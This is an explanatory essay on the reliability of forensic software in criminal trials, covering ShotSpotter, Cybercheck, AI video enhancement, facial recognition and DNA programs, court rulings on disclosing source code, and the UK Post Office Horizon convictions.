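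Police have overstated facial recognition results in warrant applications, as forensic experts have overstated their findings on the witness stand. Cuellar and colleagues note that some officers have called an unverified search result a "100% match". Yu and Wessler say that the Maryland police concealed the search from the court when they applied for a warrant to arrest Kimberlee Williams. Contextual bias also recurs, because an officer who compares two photographs usually knows that the computer has already paired them. Defendants again lack the information to challenge the evidence. In Miami, fewer than 7% of them learned that police had used the software.

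Courts have not repeated the mistake of admitting the method by citing one another, mainly because prosecutors seldom offer a search result as evidence.

At least some places do not routinely review past cases. Florida's FACES system had no audits for misuse, according to Biometric Update. Police there arrested Beau Burgess over a hotel fraud that took place while he was at work 70 miles away, according to his timecard. When a local news outlet asked about the case, the Orlando police at first denied using facial recognition. According to Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong*, an internal investigation later found that officers had run a FACES search, relied on a decades-old mugshot and put Burgess in a line-up, where a hotel employee picked him.

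## Gunshot alerts, tracking reports and AI-enhanced video

NIST has measured the accuracy of facial recognition programs on millions of photographs, but three other commercial products reached criminal courts with little or no independent testing. ShotSpotter listens for gunfire, Cybercheck produced reports on where a suspect's devices had been, and Topaz Video AI sharpens blurred footage. Prosecutors offered the evidence from ShotSpotter and Cybercheck, and a defendant offered the sharpened video.

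### How ShotSpotter works

SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, installs microphones on roofs and street lamps. When several of them pick up the same bang, a computer estimates where it came from by comparing the arrival times. Sound travels at about 343 meters a second in mild weather, so if one sensor picks up the bang 0.58 seconds before another, the source was about 200 meters closer to the first sensor. The points that fit that description form a curve on the map. A third sensor adds a second curve, and the gun should be where the curves cross.

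Armies used this method to find enemy artillery in the First World War, and the physics is sound. In a city, errors arise because buildings block and reflect the sound. Suppose two sensors stand 1,000 meters apart and someone fires on the line between them, 400 meters from the first. If a building blocks the direct path, the first sensor may pick up only an echo, perhaps 0.1 seconds late, which moves the estimated position by 17 meters. An error that size matters little when sending a patrol car, but it could place the gun in the wrong yard.

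Deciding whether the bang was a gunshot is harder. Software classifies the sound by its shape and loudness, then an employee listens to the recording and can change the label before the alert goes to the police, usually within a minute. If the case goes to court, a company analyst may study the recording again to count and time the shots, so the evidence jurors hear can depend on two people's judgments.

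### Silvon Simmons and the fifth shot

In 2016 Joseph Ferrigno, a police officer in Rochester, New York, shot Silvon Simmons three times after mistaking the car Simmons was in for one linked to an investigation. Ferrigno said Simmons had fired at him, and prosecutors charged Simmons with attempted aggravated murder, as Jeng recounts.

The Associated Press later reported that ShotSpotter's software had attributed the sounds to a helicopter. After the police contacted the company, an analyst reported four gunshots, the number Ferrigno had fired. In a later lawsuit, Simmons alleged that the police then asked the company to search for more shots, that the analyst found a fifth, and that the company and the police lost or destroyed the original recording.

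Only the fifth shot could have been Simmons's, so the prosecution's case depended on it. The jury acquitted him of trying to kill Ferrigno but convicted him of possessing a gun. In 2018 Judge Christopher Ciaccio reversed that conviction, ruling that ShotSpotter was not reliable enough to support it alone. "This case did not have buttressing evidence," he said, according to the Democrat and Chronicle's *Judge tosses conviction of man accused of shooting at cop* (2018).

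To weigh the ShotSpotter evidence, the jurors needed to know how often an analyst looking for an extra shot hears one that nobody fired. An ordinary accuracy figure would not have helped them much. Researchers could measure the rate of such errors by firing known numbers of shots on streets that echo and giving the recordings to analysts who don't know the count. New York courts use the Frye test, so the judge could have demanded such evidence at a pretrial hearing. The request to look for more shots is also a clear case of contextual bias, because the analyst knew what the police hoped to find.

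Simmons sued Ferrigno and the city, and the ShotSpotter recording came up again on appeal in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2025), where the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against him. In *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, SoundThinking's chief executive, Clark, and a colleague, Dooher, write that the judges found the audio properly authenticated, relevant and helpful to the jury. They call the technology "court-tested and court-approved" and the result "a matter of federal case law".

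That overstates the ruling, which was a summary order, a short decision that does not bind later courts. By the company's own account, the judges found that the recording was what it appeared to be and could help jurors follow the events. Neither finding establishes an error rate. The danger is that other judges will cite the order as if it did, which is how bite-mark evidence spread after the Bundy decision.

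### Michael Williams and the car window

On the night of May 31, 2020, someone shot Safarian Herring while he was riding in Michael Williams's car in Chicago. Prosecutors charged Williams with murder and said he had fired inside the car. Williams, who was 65, said the bullet had come in through an open window. He spent nearly a year in jail, according to an Associated Press investigation reprinted in The Independent as *Police jailed a man for murder; algorithm was key evidence* (2021). In July 2021 a judge dismissed the case at the prosecutors' request.

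ShotSpotter at first labeled the sound a firecracker and placed it a mile away, according to the Pulitzer Center, which funded the investigation. The company disputes the claim about location, saying that the map coordinates never changed and that the distant address was the street address of the large park beside the road.

Even if the company is right about the coordinates and the sound was a gunshot, the alert would be almost no evidence of who fired. A shot inside the car and a shot a few feet outside it would produce practically the same dot on the map, so the likelihood ratio for the two accounts is about 1. The alert may even have favored Williams. According to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*, Chicago's contract warned that in most cases nobody could rely on the system to detect shots inside vehicles or buildings. If so, an alert was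 more likely if someone had fired from outside.

The city agreed to pay Williams $500,000 in 2026. SoundThinking (2026) responded that it was not a party to his lawsuit, that ShotSpotter identifies gunfire, not individuals, and that police and prosecutors alone decide whom to arrest and charge. Its chief executive, Ralph Clark, said prosecutors had misapplied the evidence, CBS News reported. Herring's killing is still unsolved.

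Clark has a point, because the prosecutors used the alert to determine whether the shot came from inside a car, which the system cannot show. But the company also supplies reports and witnesses for trials, and by 2021 courts had received its evidence in some 200 cases. It could have stated this limit in every court report. The prosecutors also lacked a simple test, in which researchers would fire blanks inside and beside parked cars and see which shots set off an alert. The trial judge could have asked for the results of such a test, and so could the prosecutors before they charged anyone.

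### Between 9% and 97%

SoundThinking has long advertised an accuracy of 97%. A consulting firm hired by the company based the figure on the errors that police customers had reported, so an alert counted as correct if officers found nothing at the scene and didn't complain. The FBI's one-in-11-million error rate for fingerprints had the same flaw. In a 2017 trial in San Francisco, the company's forensic analyst, Paul Greene, testified that its sales and marketing staff, not its engineers, had come up with an earlier accuracy guarantee.

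Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 gunshot alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of them. New York City's comptroller reviewed the 940 alerts that officers responded to in June 2023. Officers confirmed 122 shootings (13%), judged 47 alerts unfounded (5%) and could not confirm or rule out a shooting in the other 771 (82%).

Such figures don't show that most alerts are false, though critics often present them as proof of this. A gunman may drive off before the police arrive, and a revolver leaves no cartridge cases on the ground. In New York, anywhere from 13% to 95% of the alerts could have been real gunfire. The 82% between those limits is the most informative number, because it means that officers on the street usually cannot tell whether the system was right.

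None of these percentages is a false positive rate either. Calculating one would require counting all the firecrackers, backfires and slammed doors that the sensors picked up and finding what share the company reported as gunfire. The Innocence Project (2025) argued in a court brief that ShotSpotter had never undergone the testing needed to justify police stopping someone because of an alert without other evidence of gunfire.

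Cities are in the best position to demand such a test, because they pay for the system and could make the test a condition of the contract. Detroit's city council must follow a local law on community input before it extends a surveillance contract. Residents sued, saying the council had skipped the required steps when it renewed ShotSpotter, and in October 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled in their favor, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Michigan Appeals Court sides with residents over Detroit’s use of ShotSpotter technology* (2025). A public process gives residents a chance to ask for error rates, but the process itself doesn't produce them.

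### Cybercheck

The Canadian company Global Intelligence sold Cybercheck to police for as little as $309 a case. Its founder, Adam Mosher, testified that more than 700 algorithms searched public information online and assembled a suspect's "cyber profile" from email addresses, social media accounts and other identifiers. The system then reported, sometimes years after the event, which wireless networks the profile's devices had contacted and when. Mosher said no human was involved between the detective's request and the finished report. In November 2022 he said 345 agencies had used Cybercheck for about 24,000 searches.

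If this had worked, police could have placed almost anyone at a crime scene without a warrant. For *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024), WIRED asked Rob Lee and other specialists at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, to review the reports. Lee said that an analyst can learn when a phone contacted a particular router only by intercepting the signal or getting access to the phone or the network's records. None of this information is public. The company replied only that it had no single source for such data.

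The closest thing to a test of Cybercheck happened by accident. Someone shot and killed 20-month-old Tyree Halsell in Akron, Ohio, on August 2, 2020. Police suspected Phillip Mendoza, but location data from Sprint and Google did not place him at the scene. An employee who asked Cybercheck about Mendoza apparently typed August 20 by mistake. The report put him at the scene on August 20 and gave its accuracy as 93.13%.

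Cybercheck later produced a second report with the right date but the same time of day, networks and accuracy figure. Global Intelligence stood by both reports and said it was not uncommon for the same device to be at a place on two dates. Mendoza could have visited twice, but it is very unlikely that he did so at the same minute and for the same length of time. More likely, the date made no difference to the result. If so, the report would have been the same whether or not he was there on August 2, and its likelihood ratio was 1.

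Any police department could have run this test on purpose by entering the names of 50 employees, with dates when they were provably elsewhere, and counting how many of them Cybercheck placed at the scene. At the lowest price, this would have cost about $15,000, half of what Ohio's state investigators agreed to pay for a trial contract.

Instead, courts heard Mosher's own figures. He testified that only one of some 2,900 location searches since January 2021 had been wrong. Customers told a different story:

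- Ohio's state investigators served a warrant for an email account in one report, and the provider said that the address had never existed.
- A detective in Aurora, Colorado, visited the home where a suspect had supposedly connected to a router. The resident of more than 20 years had never had a router by that name.
- An analyst in Mississippi said that the "suspects" Cybercheck named in a missing-child case were "completely false".

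Although some customers were unhappy with Cybercheck, Aurora's police said it had been "beneficial" in two of their five cases. Neither case led to an arrest. An Illinois sergeant got a lead that an abducted girl was in Oregon, but couldn't use it to get a warrant because it came with no supporting evidence.

Cybercheck did not save the records behind its conclusions. Mosher told a Texas court that saving everything it searched was unrealistic because the data amounted to zettabytes, each a trillion gigabytes. But the search in another Akron murder case covered 1.1 petabytes, roughly a millionth of a zettabyte, according to a defense filing described in an NBC News report on the AI Incident Database. The company needed to keep only the few records that linked the person to the router. Without them, nobody could repeat the analysis, as laboratories had done with thousands of old STRmix results.

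Mosher's testimony about himself and his product was also discredited. He told one court that the University of Saskatchewan had peer-reviewed Cybercheck. The university said it had done research under a contract with the company but had not submitted the work anywhere, and had no part in the document he produced as proof. He told a Colorado judge that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases. In one, the defendant pleaded guilty on the first day and Mosher did not testify. In the other, nobody was charged. Global Intelligence said Mosher had felt he should mention all his dealings with courts, including statements he had given to investigators. The Colorado prosecutors dropped their case.

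### How the Cybercheck cases ended

Cybercheck reports mostly failed when defense lawyers challenged them. A New York judge excluded one in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that the method was reliable or well accepted. In Midland County, Texas, a report placed Sergio Cerna near a murder scene based on a wireless printer, with a stated accuracy of 97.25%. Prosecutors withdrew the report halfway through a Daubert hearing, before the defense could question Mosher. Nobody could find the printer any longer. A jury convicted Cerna without the report.

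In Akron, Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, asked for a Daubert hearing, and prosecutors dropped the report two days before the scheduled hearing. They also withdrew reports in three other murder cases. Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024 and received at least 15 years.

His plea is a reason to be careful about what the false report shows, since a worthless report can point to a guilty man, especially when police supply the name. Brad Gessner of the county prosecutor's office told WIRED that in the cases that went to trial, Cybercheck had matched what detectives found by themselves. That agreement is weak support for the tool if the detectives had told it whom they suspected. According to a 2024 Ohio Court of Appeals opinion, one report in the murder case against Demonte and Demetrius Carr placed another man near the killing of the Carrs' brother and the Carrs near the killing of that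 man. The report thus gave the prosecution both a motive and an opportunity.

Prosecutors appealed several rulings that had excluded Cybercheck reports, and they won at least one appeal on grounds unrelated to accuracy. In the case of Javion Rankin, a trial judge had ordered prosecutors to hand over Cybercheck's software and excluded the report when they said they could not get it. The Ohio Court of Appeals reversed the exclusion in September 2024, in *State v. Rankin* (2024). The trial judge had tried to reproduce the results himself on Google and put pictures of his searches in his order, but judges may not investigate the facts on their own. He had also not considered whether prosecutors were able to comply or whether a milder penalty would be enough. His suspicion of Cybercheck was reasonable, but he should have made prosecutors prove its reliability at a hearing where Mosher would be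 cross-examined.

Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black had gone to trial earlier. Their lawyers did not challenge the Cybercheck evidence, juries convicted both men of murder, and an appeals court upheld the convictions. As in older cases, a defendant's protection depended on whether his lawyer thought to question the method. Prosecutors withdrew reports from pending cases, which is easier than reopening finished ones. The other evidence may have been enough to convict both men, but finding out would take a review like the one the FBI gave its old hair-comparison cases.

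### Pixels the camera never recorded

Film restorers and editors have a legitimate use for the third tool, Topaz Video AI. It makes old or small footage look good on a large screen, and they don't need every detail it adds to be accurate.

Enlarging a digital image means filling in new pixels between the recorded ones. The simplest method, called nearest neighbor, copies the closest recorded pixel. The result looks blocky, but every value came from the camera. Other methods average the neighbors, so a new pixel halfway between pixels with brightness 100 and 200 gets 150. Anyone can repeat either calculation and get the same result.

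Developers train a machine-learning enhancement program on sharp images and shrunken copies of them until it can turn a small image into a convincing large one. But many different sharp scenes shrink to the same blurry image. For example, a poor camera might record four neighboring points with brightnesses of 0, 200, 0 and 200, a pattern of fine stripes, as a single pixel of 100. It would also record a plain gray patch as 100. The program fills in stripes or gray depending on which was more common in similar training images. The result is usually right, but a viewer cannot tell from the footage when it is wrong. In video of a shooting, the program may show a phone as a gun or a gun as a phone.

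Joshua Puloka sought to use AI-enhanced video to defend himself against three murder charges. He shot a man and two bystanders outside a bar near Seattle in 2021, and said he had tried to calm a dispute and then fired in self-defense. A bystander filmed about 10 seconds of it on an iPhone. The defense expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, described the footage as low-resolution, with motion blur and "blocky" edges, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. He ran it through Topaz's AI program and an ordinary editing program. Quimbee's *State v. Puloka* notes that he was a videographer with no training in forensic video analysis.

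The prosecution's expert, Grant Fredericks, told the court that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. A program gets that increase by making each frame four times as wide and four times as tall, so at least 15 of every 16 pixels did not come from the phone. Fredericks cited guidance from a national working group on digital evidence that nearest neighbor is the most accurate way to enlarge small objects, according to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*.

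Judge Leroy McCullogh excluded the enhanced video on March 29, 2024, in what was probably the first American ruling of its kind. Washington uses the Frye test, so he had to decide whose acceptance of the program counted. Filmmakers had widely accepted it, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that he looked to forensic video analysts, who had not. In bite mark cases, judges had instead relied on the dentists who practiced the method. McCullogh also found that no one, including the defense's expert, could evaluate how the program reached its results. It used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", he wrote. He feared that the video would muddle what eyewitnesses remembered and lead to a trial within a trial about the software.

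In Puloka's favor, jurors watching a blurred clip also fill in what they can't see, and they do it without any training data. But they know the clip is blurred and can discount their impressions, whereas a sharp picture gives them no such warning.

The missing test would be easier to run for video than for almost any other kind of forensic evidence. Researchers could film staged fights with a good camera, so that they know who held what and who moved first, and then blur and compress the footage until it resembled a bystander's clip. They would enhance it and ask viewers the same factual questions about each version. If viewers of the enhanced clips gave more right answers and no more confident wrong ones, a court would have a reason to admit such a video. The study would have to use the same version and settings of the program as the expert did. A judge can ask for this, and the party offering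 the video ought to supply it. (Detecting a video that somebody has faked is a separate problem, since Puloka's expert didn't hide what he had done.)

McCullogh's ruling binds no other court, though Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* still treated it as the landmark decision in December 2025. The article also mentions a guide that tells judges to ask whether an AI application is "authentic, relevant, reliable, and material". The decision did Puloka little harm, because the jury could still watch the original 10 seconds of video, which were already in evidence. Simmons's jury, by contrast, had to weigh a fifth shot before any judge had ruled on whether the method used to find it was reliable.

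## What defendants may inspect

In the Rankin case in Akron, the trial judge excluded a Cybercheck report because prosecutors could not produce the company's software, but an appeals court reversed the ruling. Judges elsewhere have differed on how much of a DNA or facial recognition program a defendant may see, partly because only some defendants could pay an expert to explain the request.

American defendants usually rely on two rights. *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favors the accused. State rules on discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, often require them to hand over more. The Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment lets defendants face and cross-examine the witnesses against them. Neither right fits software well, because a company often holds the records and nobody can cross-examine a program.

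### What an expert would ask for

Source code, the instructions programmers write, gets most of the attention in court. An article for defense lawyers in The Champion (2018) describes a wider range of reviews, from running the finished program to reading its design and testing documents.

| Material | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Source code | Whether the program does what its published description says |
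| Training data, for machine learning | Whether the examples resemble the evidence, and whether the developers tested the program on examples it had already learned from |
| Validation data | Whether the test samples were as difficult as the evidence, and how the researchers counted inconclusive answers |
| Version history and bug reports | Whether anyone tested the version used in the case, and which faults the developers already knew about |
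| Settings and inputs | Choices that favor one side, or a mistyped date |
| Logs and complete output | Other candidates, edited photographs, and earlier runs that gave a different answer |
| A working copy | How the result changes when the expert alters an assumption or enters a person who was provably elsewhere |

How useful each item is depends on the program. Experts can learn little from reading a neural network's code, because the network's behavior comes mostly from the numbers it acquired in training. They would learn more by running the network. But if a DNA program follows written rules, they can sometimes find an undisclosed rule by reading its code.

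Some of the material may no longer exist, and nobody can rerun an analysis without a copy of the software version that produced it. Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, testified in 2014 that TrueAllele had gone through 25 versions since 1999 and that his team had "made no effort to preserve" the earlier ones, according to a concurring opinion in the New York Court of Appeals' *People v Wakefield* (2022).

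### Chubbs: the code as a trade secret

In 1977 someone killed a 17-year-old in her apartment in Long Beach, California. Police arrested Martell Chubbs in 2012, and a private laboratory matched his DNA to sperm from the victim. About one African American in 10,000 would have the same profile. Prosecutors then sent the sample to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software produced a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion (1.62 billion billion). Chubbs's lawyer asked for the source code to find out why the two figures differed so much.

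The trial judge ordered Perlin to produce the code under a protective order limiting who could see it and how they could use it. When prosecutors refused to hand it over, the judge excluded the TrueAllele results. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015). It applied a test from civil lawsuits, under which a party who wants a trade secret must first make a "particularized showing" that it is relevant and necessary. Chubbs's expert had said that access to the code was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but had not explained how he would use it. The court also held that the right to confront witnesses applies at trial and does not entitle a defendant to privileged material beforehand.

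Although the criticism of the expert's statement was fair, the test is hard to pass because experts can seldom describe faults in code they have not seen. In *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, Tashea objects that the court kept the code hidden by raising the burden on the defense.

Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and was sentenced to seven years and eight months, according to slides by Cybergenetics. The slides also list results from other methods on the same data. The simplest gave about 10,000, while STRmix and EuroForMix, which use much more of the data, gave tens of quadrillions. The comparison suggests that the gap came mainly from the choice of method, though Cybergenetics has an interest in it. If so, Chubbs's lawyer could have found this out by running rival programs, without reading any code.

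*Innovating Criminal Justice* (2018) describes how Perlin refused to show TrueAllele's code to an expert for Billy Ray Johnson, another California defendant, even under a protective order, and how the judge would not compel him to. In 2018 a California appeals court overturned an order to produce the STRmix program, its code and its developer's internal validation studies, according to Justia's summary of *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)*.

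### New York opens its own program

New York City's medical examiner's office wrote a DNA program called the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and used it in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 until phasing it out in 2017, ProPublica reported. For years the office persuaded judges to keep the code secret. In July 2016 federal judge Valerie Caproni ruled in *United States v. Johnson* that the code was relevant, at least to a Daubert hearing, and let the defense examine it under a protective order, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*.

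Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defense, found a function that the medical examiner's publications did not mention. It checked how common the alleles at each locus were, and if their frequencies added up to more than 0.97, it dropped the locus from the calculation without telling the user. The case against such a function is easy to see in a made-up example. Suppose four loci have ratios of 20, 10, 5 and 0.05, so the last one favors the defendant. Together they give:

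20 × 10 × 5 × 0.05 = 50

Without the last locus, the ratio is 1,000. Dropping a locus could also help a defendant, but critics concluded that the function tended to overstate the evidence of guilt.

FST had been through validation studies, but the programmers may have added the function after one of them, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's later ruling on TrueAllele, *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). A validation study does not test changes made after it, and in this case only examining the code revealed the function.

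In October 2017 Caproni lifted the protective order at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code online, according to its article *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. A public laboratory with no sales to protect had kept the code secret. In 2020 New York's highest court ruled by a slim majority that a trial court should not have admitted FST results without a hearing on whether scientists accepted them, according to *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022).

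### Pickett: access under a protective order

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a 10-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett nearby. The laboratory could not interpret the DNA on a revolver found along his escape route, but the TrueAllele software linked it to him.

New Jersey then used the Frye test in criminal cases, so the judge held a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted TrueAllele. Cybergenetics offered to let Pickett's expert, again Adams, inspect the code. He would have had to read it while supervised and video recorded, take notes by hand, and accept an automatic fine of $1 million for any breach. He could not have run the program. The company later dropped some of its conditions but kept the liability and the requirement that notes be handwritten. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000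 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. He meant this as a reason not to read the code, but it better supports giving reviewers a copy they can search and run.

The trial judge denied access, and the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed the decision in February 2021. The appellate judges reasoned that a program can carry out a sound method incorrectly. PCAST had said that independent scientists should check for this. Cybergenetics and police laboratories had conducted all 36 validation studies of TrueAllele. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written or co-written six and advised on the seventh.

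Eighteen courts had already refused to give defendants the code. The Appellate Division was not persuaded by their rulings, because those courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony and on one another, beginning with a Pennsylvania ruling in 2012. It called the result a "house of cards", which would describe the bite-mark decisions after *Marx* equally well.

A New Jersey defendant must still show a particularized need for the code. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. Adams's 24-page statement met this test because it described what he would examine and why handwritten notes were not enough. The court's order covered the code, bug reports, change logs, and design and testing records.

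The ruling relied too heavily on STRmix, because the judges conceded that testing had found its faults first. FST is much better evidence that code needs to be read, since its validation studies had not revealed the missing loci.

A federal court also ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code in *United States v. Ellis*, the first federal case to do so. Graham, Attaran and Matthews note in *Litigating DNA Software Panel* (2022) that the protective order covered much more than the code. By March 2021, reviewers who had been limited to pen and paper had won a copy of TrueAllele that they could run, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021).

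### Wakefield: the code not required

In 2010 someone strangled a man in his apartment in upstate New York with a guitar amplifier cord. The state police laboratory could calculate only modest statistics for DNA on the victim's shirt collar and forearm, about 1 in 1,088 and 1 in 422. TrueAllele's likelihood ratios linking John Wakefield to the evidence ranged from 56 million to 170 quintillion.

The New York Court of Appeals held that prosecutors could prove general acceptance of TrueAllele without disclosing its code. The judges gave most weight to validation studies, including some by the state's own laboratory, in which the program had correctly separated known DNA samples. They treated whether the code worked as intended as a separate question from whether scientists accepted the method.

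New Jersey's judges had treated the two questions as one because they counted computer scientists among the relevant experts. The defense's preparation also mattered, since Pickett had Adams as an expert and Wakefield's lawyers called none at the Frye hearing. They later asked for the code on confrontation grounds, but the Court of Appeals faulted them for never filing a motion that showed a particularized need for it.

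Judge Rivera agreed only with the outcome. She thought TrueAllele could not be considered generally accepted while its code was hidden from independent scientists, but she found the other evidence overwhelming, including Wakefield's admissions to three people that he had choked the victim. Her opinion allowed that a future defendant might get the code under a protective order. New York Appellate Digest (2022) lists that question as still open.

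### Facial recognition: from Arteaga to Miles

DNA software produces evidence for the jury, but police often use facial recognition only to find a suspect. Prosecutors therefore argue that how facial recognition works is irrelevant at trial.

The day after Thanksgiving in 2019, a man robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey. State analysts searched for his face and found no match. They offered to try again with a better image, but the detectives instead sent the footage to the New York City police. An analyst there named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two store employees then picked his photograph from line-ups. One of them had not been there during the robbery but thought she had seen the man earlier.

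Arteaga's lawyer requested 13 items, including the program's name and version, its source code and error rates, every edited copy of the image, the full list of candidates, the size of the database and the analyst's training. Prosecutors supplied the search report and the first ten candidates. The trial judge refused the rest, reasoning that the New York police held the information and that the witnesses had made the identification, while the software had only supplied a photograph.

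But as in Robert Dillon's case, the witnesses' choice depended on the search that supplied the photograph. In June 2023, the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered the judge in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* to grant Arteaga's request for all 13 items.

Arteaga never got the details of the search. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that prosecutors said they could not obtain them from another state, and that he pleaded guilty after nearly four years in jail to get home to his children. He had denied the robbery and said he had never been to New Jersey. The AI Incident Database calls his case a misidentification, but neither a plea made under that pressure nor a search that nobody could examine settles whether he was the robber. Public defenders told the news site that prosecutors were also withholding such details in other cases.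 Some vendors require police to sign non-disclosure agreements.

The state's Supreme Court took up the question after the killing of Ahmad McPherson in Jersey City in June 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched video of men nearby and gave police the nickname and Instagram account of one of them. An officer ran the profile photograph through facial recognition and reported "a positive match" for Tybear Miles. Prosecutors gave the defense four pages that appear to come from two searches. Miles ranked eighth of ten candidates in one, while photographs of him filled the top five places in the other. Without knowing the programs, settings and databases used, nobody could explain the difference.

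In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court, in *State v. Tybear Miles*, unanimously rejected Arteaga's 13 items as a fixed checklist. Prosecutors must identify the software, its version, its operator, the database and the available error rates. They must also disclose how police used the software, including the original and edited photographs and the matches. The court said this information would be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. It did not require the source code, because Miles had offered no expert statement and his lawyer had said he did not know whether the code would help. Miles may request it again if he can show a particularized need.

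This order of priorities is sensible because, for a face search, the size of the database and the list of other candidates are more useful for judging the strength of the match than thousands of lines of code. The ruling also covers searches that prosecutors never mention to the jury. The Electronic Privacy Information Center welcomed the ruling in *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026).

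But the court left the penalty for non-compliance to the trial judge. If prosecutors again say that another agency has the records, an order alone will not get them for Miles. A judge could exclude any identification that followed from the search, which would give police a reason to secure the records before running a search.

### Can a program be a witness?

Wakefield also argued under the Confrontation Clause that the source code was the real witness against him, and Perlin only its stand-in, because TrueAllele had drawn its own inferences from the data. The Court of Appeals accepted that the TrueAllele report was testimonial, meaning roughly that it was made as evidence for a prosecution. But it held that code cannot be cross-examined, and that Wakefield had been able to question both the laboratory's analyst and Perlin, who designed the program.

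Few defendants will face the software's designer in court. An analyst who bought a license may know how to operate a program but not why it gave a particular answer. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hug, 2022), Wakefield's lawyer asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether the Confrontation Clause requires disclosure of the code. The Court has not settled that question.

Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, offered a way around it in *Machine Testimony* (2017). She pointed out that courts distrust second-hand human statements because the absent speaker may be lying, mistaken or unclear, and cannot be cross-examined. Machines can mislead for comparable reasons. Their designers may build in a bias, their programmers may make errors, and their output may be ambiguous.

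Cross-examination is a poor way to find such faults, so Roth proposed substitutes. Courts could require testing before police use a machine, give defendants access to it before trial, and let them show the jury inconsistent results it gave on other occasions. She also argued that some accusatory machine output should count as coming from a witness under the Constitution. The New York court objected that the Constitution promises a face-to-face encounter with a person. Roth's answer still has force, because that encounter exists to test the evidence, and a defendant with a working copy of a program can test it far more thoroughly than he could by questioning its operator.

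In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) the Supreme Court strengthened the right to confront human analysts. A substitute expert had told a jury that seized substances were illegal drugs, relying on the notes of an analyst who did not testify. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that when an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support his own opinion, and the statements support it only if they are true, they are being offered as evidence of their truth. The Confrontation Clause therefore applies if the statements are testimonial, a question the Court left to the Arizona courts.

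*Smith* concerned statements by people, so it does not make a program a witness, but its reasoning could still matter in software cases. If one analyst decides that four people contributed to a DNA mixture and a colleague presents the resulting likelihood ratio, the defendant has a good argument that he may question the first analyst, though this would not give him a right to inspect the program.

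### The Post Office convictions

In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of people using records from a computer program whose known faults the defendants could not see. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors, usually the Post Office itself, charged more than 900 people who ran local post offices. The evidence was records from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, that showed money missing from their accounts.

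Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for records that might show faults in Horizon but did not get what they needed. Judges let the case go ahead anyway. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

English law made such a case hard to defend. A statute once required anyone relying on computer records to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed it in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, criticized it as impractical. Courts went back to presuming that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it was not. Misra needed evidence of a fault to challenge Horizon, and the best evidence was in Fujitsu's records.

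Fujitsu had kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office resisted disclosing when former branch managers sued. The claimants eventually obtained it. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and criticized the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. Parliament cleared hundreds more people by statute in 2024.

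The presumption survived the scandal and was still the law in April 2025, when submissions closed for a call for evidence on changing it that the Ministry of Justice had opened in January. It is hard to decide how far to limit the presumption, since few people want an expert to certify the clock on every phone. A court could keep it for everyday devices and drop it when a prosecution depends on one specialized program.

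Horizon was an ordinary accounting program, with no AI and no secret formula. Its list of known faults would probably have helped Misra more than its source code, and Fujitsu could easily have copied the list. STRmix's developers publish such a list. A court could require any vendor to disclose one without ruling on trade secrets.

### Explanation or testing

Brandon Garrett, who studied the trial transcripts of exonerated people, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin go further in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024). They argue that in a criminal case, the government should have to justify using any model that people cannot interpret. An interpretable, or "glass box", model lets a defendant follow the steps from the evidence to the result and spot a wrong input or a bad assumption. Garrett and Rudin reject the usual defense of opaque models, that they are more accurate. They say research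 has often found interpretable models equally accurate, so the government gives up little by choosing one.

Perlin and several courts have taken the opposing view that a program's results show whether it is reliable. On this view, if independent researchers give a closed program thousands of samples with known answers and it gets them right, nobody needs to know how. PCAST judged human examiners in the same way.

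The claim that interpretable programs are as accurate as opaque ones is most convincing for data such as criminal records, where each item already means something to a person. It is harder to apply to faces, because the best face-search programs are neural networks that work from pixels. A court that insisted on an interpretable face-search program might get a less accurate one that returns more innocent people as candidates.

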